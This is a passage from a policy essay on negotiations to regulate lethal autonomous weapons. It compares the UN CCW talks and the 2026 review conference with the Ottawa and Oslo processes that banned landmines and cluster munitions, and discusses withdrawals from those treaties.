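There is little evidence on how sensors respond to disabled people. The article's face-analysis test did not look at disability. In 2021 Gerard Quinn, then the UN's expert on the rights of disabled people, questioned whether an AI-directed weapon could tell if an assistive device made its user a threat, but he had no test results to report. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has documented bias in autonomous weapons, but think it would be "intellectually dishonest" to assume that the bias found in civilian systems would not carry over.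 They are probably right, but their argument does not establish a weapon's error rate or how it would compare with that of soldiers, who also shoot people for failing to answer.

The cluster munition treaty is an awkward precedent here. Article 2 exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, provided each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Some artillery shells of this general type release submunitions that scan the ground for an armoured vehicle and fire at it without further human decision. These submunitions plausibly meet the Red Cross definition of autonomous weapons. So the states that banned cluster munitions treated a target-finding sensor as one of the features that made a weapon acceptable. Campaigners could fairly reply that these sensors look for tanks over a small area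 for a short time, which is very different from a drone searching a town for people.

A narrower claim is easier to defend: some autonomous weapons may behave so unpredictably that their users cannot foresee or limit the effects, which would make them legally indiscriminate. At the September 2026 meeting, the Red Cross said a ban on unpredictable systems had found broad support in the expert group but was left out of the final text. Brazil complained that the group had also removed its references to reliability and predictability.

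The case for a treaty does not need the claim that every autonomous weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and may be stronger without it. If the claim were true, existing law would already forbid all these weapons, which is close to Russia's argument that no new rules are necessary. It would also make little sense to regulate some of them, as the article proposes. The mine treaty is a more useful comparison. It bans mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles. The Red Cross wants a similar rule for autonomous weapons, which would ban systems that target people. Nobody would then have to prove how often a sensor mistakes a crutch for a rifle, because letting the system target people at all would be unlawful.

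## Can the route taken for landmines and cluster munitions be repeated?

Members of the CCW could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996 or cluster munitions in 2006. Each time, a few governments invited others to negotiate elsewhere, and they had a treaty within two years. Talks on autonomous weapons have now lasted twelve years in the CCW, and many campaigners want governments to negotiate elsewhere again.

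### How the Ottawa and Oslo Processes worked

In May 1996 the CCW's members finished revising their protocol on mines. The new rules still allowed anti-personnel mines but set conditions on marking minefields and fitting some mines with self-destruct devices. That October Canada hosted a meeting of governments that wanted stricter rules. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting them back before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the first draft, governments settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December, fourteen months after the invitation.

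Norway did much the same ten years later. At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, only 25 states backed a declaration calling for an agreement against cluster munitions. Norway invited willing states to meet in Oslo in February 2007, without knowing how many would come. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin.

The voting rules were a large part of the difference. The CCW works by consensus, which a UN legal opinion quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so one delegation can stop a text that every other delegation supports. In the Ottawa Process a two-thirds majority could decide, and only states that supported a ban had full voting rights. The United States came to the final talks in Oslo asking for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. It failed to win enough support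 and did not join the treaty. In the CCW it could have held up the treaty until it got those exceptions.

A consensus rule can also protect a strong treaty from a weaker one. After 2008, the United States and other military powers kept seeking a CCW protocol that would have permitted many of the cluster munitions the new treaty banned. In 2011, Costa Rica spoke for 50 states that rejected it, and the proposal failed.

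Human Rights Watch attributes the success of both processes, and of the later nuclear ban treaty, to a common purpose, voting, firm deadlines and openness to outside groups. The common purpose came partly from the fact that most governments that disliked the aim stayed away or only observed. This made the talks quick and left the main military powers outside the treaties.

The campaigns had built support for the bans before either invitation went out. In the early 1990s, most governments saw the anti-personnel mine as an ordinary defensive weapon. Red Cross surgeons and human rights groups used figures from field hospitals to show how many people mines injured and in how many countries. Other studies questioned whether mines had much effect on the outcome of wars. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, founded in 1992, grew to more than a thousand organisations. It published lists of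 which governments supported a ban and which resisted, making resistance embarrassing.

Field evidence was probably even more important for cluster munitions, because armies argued that newer submunitions with self-destruct devices almost never failed. Norwegian People's Aid and Norway's defence research institute examined what one such model, the M85, had left behind in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. They found that about a tenth of the M85s had failed to explode, many times the rate its supporters had cited. After that, it was very hard to argue for exempting the M85. The aid group and the state institute published the findings together, an example of how closely campaigners and friendly governments cooperated.

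### Latin America's record and Muñoz's appeal

In 2020, Muñoz and Díaz called on Latin America to lead again, citing the region's part in earlier treaties and Central America's clearance of its mines by 2010. The diplomatic record largely supports them. Mexico and Peru belonged to the small core group that ran the Oslo Process with Norway, and Lima hosted its second conference. But the region was less united than the appeal implies. Brazil has made cluster munitions and never joined the treaty banning them, and Argentina and Venezuela have also stayed out. Cuba is not a party to the mine treaty. The mine clearance is impressive and shows that Central American governments kept a promise, but it is not evidence that they can persuade other governments to join them.

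Latin American governments did take the lead soon afterwards, although nothing suggests that the paper was the reason. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons, where more than 30 governments called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. Caribbean, West African and other governments held meetings over the next year or so, and Austria hosted a global conference in Vienna in April 2024. The Ottawa and Oslo Processes had also used regional conferences to bring in governments without large delegations in Geneva.

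By November 2022, Muñoz had given up on the CCW. That month, Díaz Figueroa and colleagues called for a different forum and considered a treaty in the CCW all but impossible. Human Rights Watch reached the same conclusion that month but, unlike them, based it on the Ottawa and Oslo precedents.

Human Rights Watch gave two examples from 2022. In March, Russia refused to adopt the agenda of the CCW's expert group, saying that sanctions had kept its delegates from travelling. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days, and the other three were informal. In July, Russia and India interrupted a campaign group as it commented on the draft report. Other states, including the United States, defended the speaker, and the chair let the group continue.

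### From New York back to Geneva

Supporters next tried the UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote and a majority can decide. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Officials from 96 countries attended the two days of talks in New York in May 2025, but they had no authority to negotiate.

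The Assembly then sent the subject back to Geneva. Its 2025 resolution, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes, called on CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". Reaching Critical Will recorded that the CCW's annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate and adopted a report that set the dates for 2026.

Still, the number of states ready to negotiate inside the CCW grew from 42 in September 2025, when Brazil spoke for them, to more than 70 by August 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its elements by consensus. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced an agreement among 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

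That agreement was weaker than it sounded. Turkey said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The elements mostly apply existing law. They recommend a responsible human chain of command, limits on the type of target and on the area and duration of an attack, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. They include neither of the bans the Red Cross wanted.

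On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on CCW members to go ahead with negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States and Israel voted against, and China abstained.

### The night of 20 November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposed mandates for the expert group. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed two years. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which governments could revise easily and apply without waiting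 for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Mandate | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

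A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, and Stop Killer Robots' count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives an idea of the size of that camp. The plan failed on the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed. Løvold openly favours a treaty, and some of the account is hearsay, but the order of events is clear enough. On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could quite explain. Later it referred to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was removed too. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions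 and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions had been removed.

According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the final document gives the expert group two years to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group must work out how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and consider whether that law needs further development. It must also recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Both the group's report and its recommendation need consensus. The document also records that the conference failed to adopt its agenda or rules of procedure.

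This outcome supports most of what Muñoz and her co-authors argued in 2022. A large majority wanted negotiations, and a very small number of governments could prevent them. The same governments can object again in 2028. Still, the CCW has made a little progress. Its previous mandate was for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and the experts must now write the instrument itself. A binding protocol remains formally possible. But progress is slow given that these weapons are already in use, and the Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity.

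The better reason to stay in the CCW is that the United States, Russia and China belong to it. All three have joined its protocol on blinding lasers, but none has joined the mine treaty or the cluster munition treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made elsewhere would probably start without them. Supporters of leaving can reply that a weak protocol that includes Russia may protect fewer people than a strong treaty that doesn't. That depends on whether a treaty can change the behaviour of states that never join, as the mine ban did to some extent.

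It is also unclear how many governments would move the talks to another forum. The 163 votes in October were for negotiating in the CCW, and the 70-odd states that said they were ready to start also meant in the CCW. Even Stop Killer Robots advised governments in August 2026 to seek a CCW protocol first. Some of these states may accept an invitation to another forum now that the CCW has turned them down, but others have said that rules without the major powers are not worth much. Japan, for example, told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules agreed by consensus, with the technologically advanced states taking part.

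A binding instrument on autonomous weapons has the support of 98 states, far more than the 25 that favoured one on cluster munitions in 2006. Four of the seven states behind the one-year proposal (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) were in Norway's core group on cluster munitions. But as of early December 2026, no government appears to have issued an invitation like Canada's or Norway's.

### Rosert and Sauer's case against the old model

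Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, German political scientists who favour binding rules, argued in 2020 that the campaign was copying its predecessors too closely. They compared autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines, which states banned outside the CCW, and blinding lasers, which states banned under it in 1995.

The campaign against blinding lasers was small and quiet. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and tried to persuade governments in private. The injury was easy to picture. The United States first opposed a ban but later supported a narrow one, on lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, so they gave up little.

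Rosert and Sauer think autonomous weapons lack what made both campaigns work. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and that a user may be able to switch on or off, rather than a kind of object like a mine or a blinding laser. Autonomous weapons also leave no characteristic wound, so campaigners have no equivalent of the photographs of amputees that helped the campaign against mines so much. The phrase "killer robots" gets attention but sounds like science fiction, which helps governments that would rather wait. Campaigners also argue, as they did about mines, that these weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but that may stop being true if the machines improve.

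They recommended three changes:

- *Argument.* Campaigners should put human dignity first and say that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Better sensors do not answer that objection.
- *Treaty design.* States should write a positive duty to keep human control into law, instead of trying to ban a category of weapon.
- *Forum.* Supporters should stay in the CCW and press it to take decisions by majority vote. Rosert and Sauer point out that consensus is a custom there, which the convention does not strictly require.

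Campaigners have largely accepted the second recommendation. Rosert and Sauer noted that Stop Killer Robots was already moving that way, and by 2022 both Human Rights Watch and Díaz Figueroa and colleagues wanted such duties alongside bans. Muñoz's position already partly matched the first recommendation. Muñoz and Díaz's list of reasons for a ban, from the same year as the critique, puts human dignity first and the law of armed conflict third. But the 2022 article returns to the argument that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate like mines, a comparison Rosert and Sauer warned against.

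The disagreement about the forum is harder to settle. In 2020 only 30 states supported a ban, and Austria was the only EU member among them. Rosert and Sauer thought a move to another forum needed roughly a third of the world's states, some of them influential, and a government willing to lead. Human Rights Watch replied in effect that waiting would not help, because the CCW would produce voluntary commitments at best, and that frustration with a blocked forum had set off all three earlier processes. Since then the campaign has won the support of well over a third of states. The seven-state proposal also brought together European and Latin American governments, a combination that Rosert and Sauer had found missing, but no government has yet taken the lead.

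Their own alternative, majority voting within the CCW, now looks weaker. The conference could not adopt its rules of procedure, so it was a poor place to introduce majority voting, and the majority spent the last night making concessions to keep everyone in agreement. If supporters did force a vote, the outvoted powers could refuse to join the protocol, which would then lack the wider membership that was the reason for staying in the CCW.

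Their argument about the type of weapon has held up best. Armies gave up mines and blinding lasers that many of their own officers thought they could do without. After several years of drone warfare in Ukraine, few officers would say they could do without autonomy.

### The states that left

The two treaties have also lost members. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty and has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. In a joint statement in March 2025, the Baltic and Polish defence ministers said that the military threat to NATO's eastern members had grown sharply and that their troops should be free to use any weapon that might help defend the border.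 Lithuania's government made a similar case for cluster munitions, which it considered effective against a large invading force. All five governments promised to keep following the law of armed conflict.

In 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the mine treaty, though it has not left. The treaty has no provision for suspension. A member may withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends.

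These losses are serious, and they occurred where the treaty would have mattered most in a new war. Finland and Poland joined the Ottawa Convention only in 2012, and each then destroyed about a million mines. Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since talked about producing new ones.

There is much more evidence in the treaties' favor. About 160 states remain in the mine treaty. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Landmine Monitor. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still do or keep the right to. Open trade in them almost stopped. Members of the cluster munition treaty have destroyed nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million submunitions. Some of the destroyed weapons were old and due for disposal anyway, so not all of this destruction resulted from the treaties. But whatever its motive,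 a government that has destroyed its stock cannot use it in the next crisis.

The treaties have a weaker and less certain effect on countries that haven't joined them. The United States never joined the mine ban treaty but has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and campaigners reasonably give the stigma some of the credit. The stigma did not stop the United States from sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. It seems to restrain governments that can manage without the weapon, but much less once they think they may be invaded.

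That hurts the prospects of a similar ban on autonomous weapons, because the governments most afraid of invasion are among those investing in drones. A treaty that banned systems that target people and regulated the rest would require less of them than the mine treaty did. An army could still send an autonomous drone against a column of tanks, as long as a person kept adequate control over where and when it attacked.

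The withdrawals also make the CCW look somewhat better than it did in 1996, when campaigners rejected its mine protocol as far too weak. The five states that left the Ottawa Convention are still bound by that protocol. But Russia is bound by it too, and its conduct in Ukraine suggests that the protocol can have little effect.
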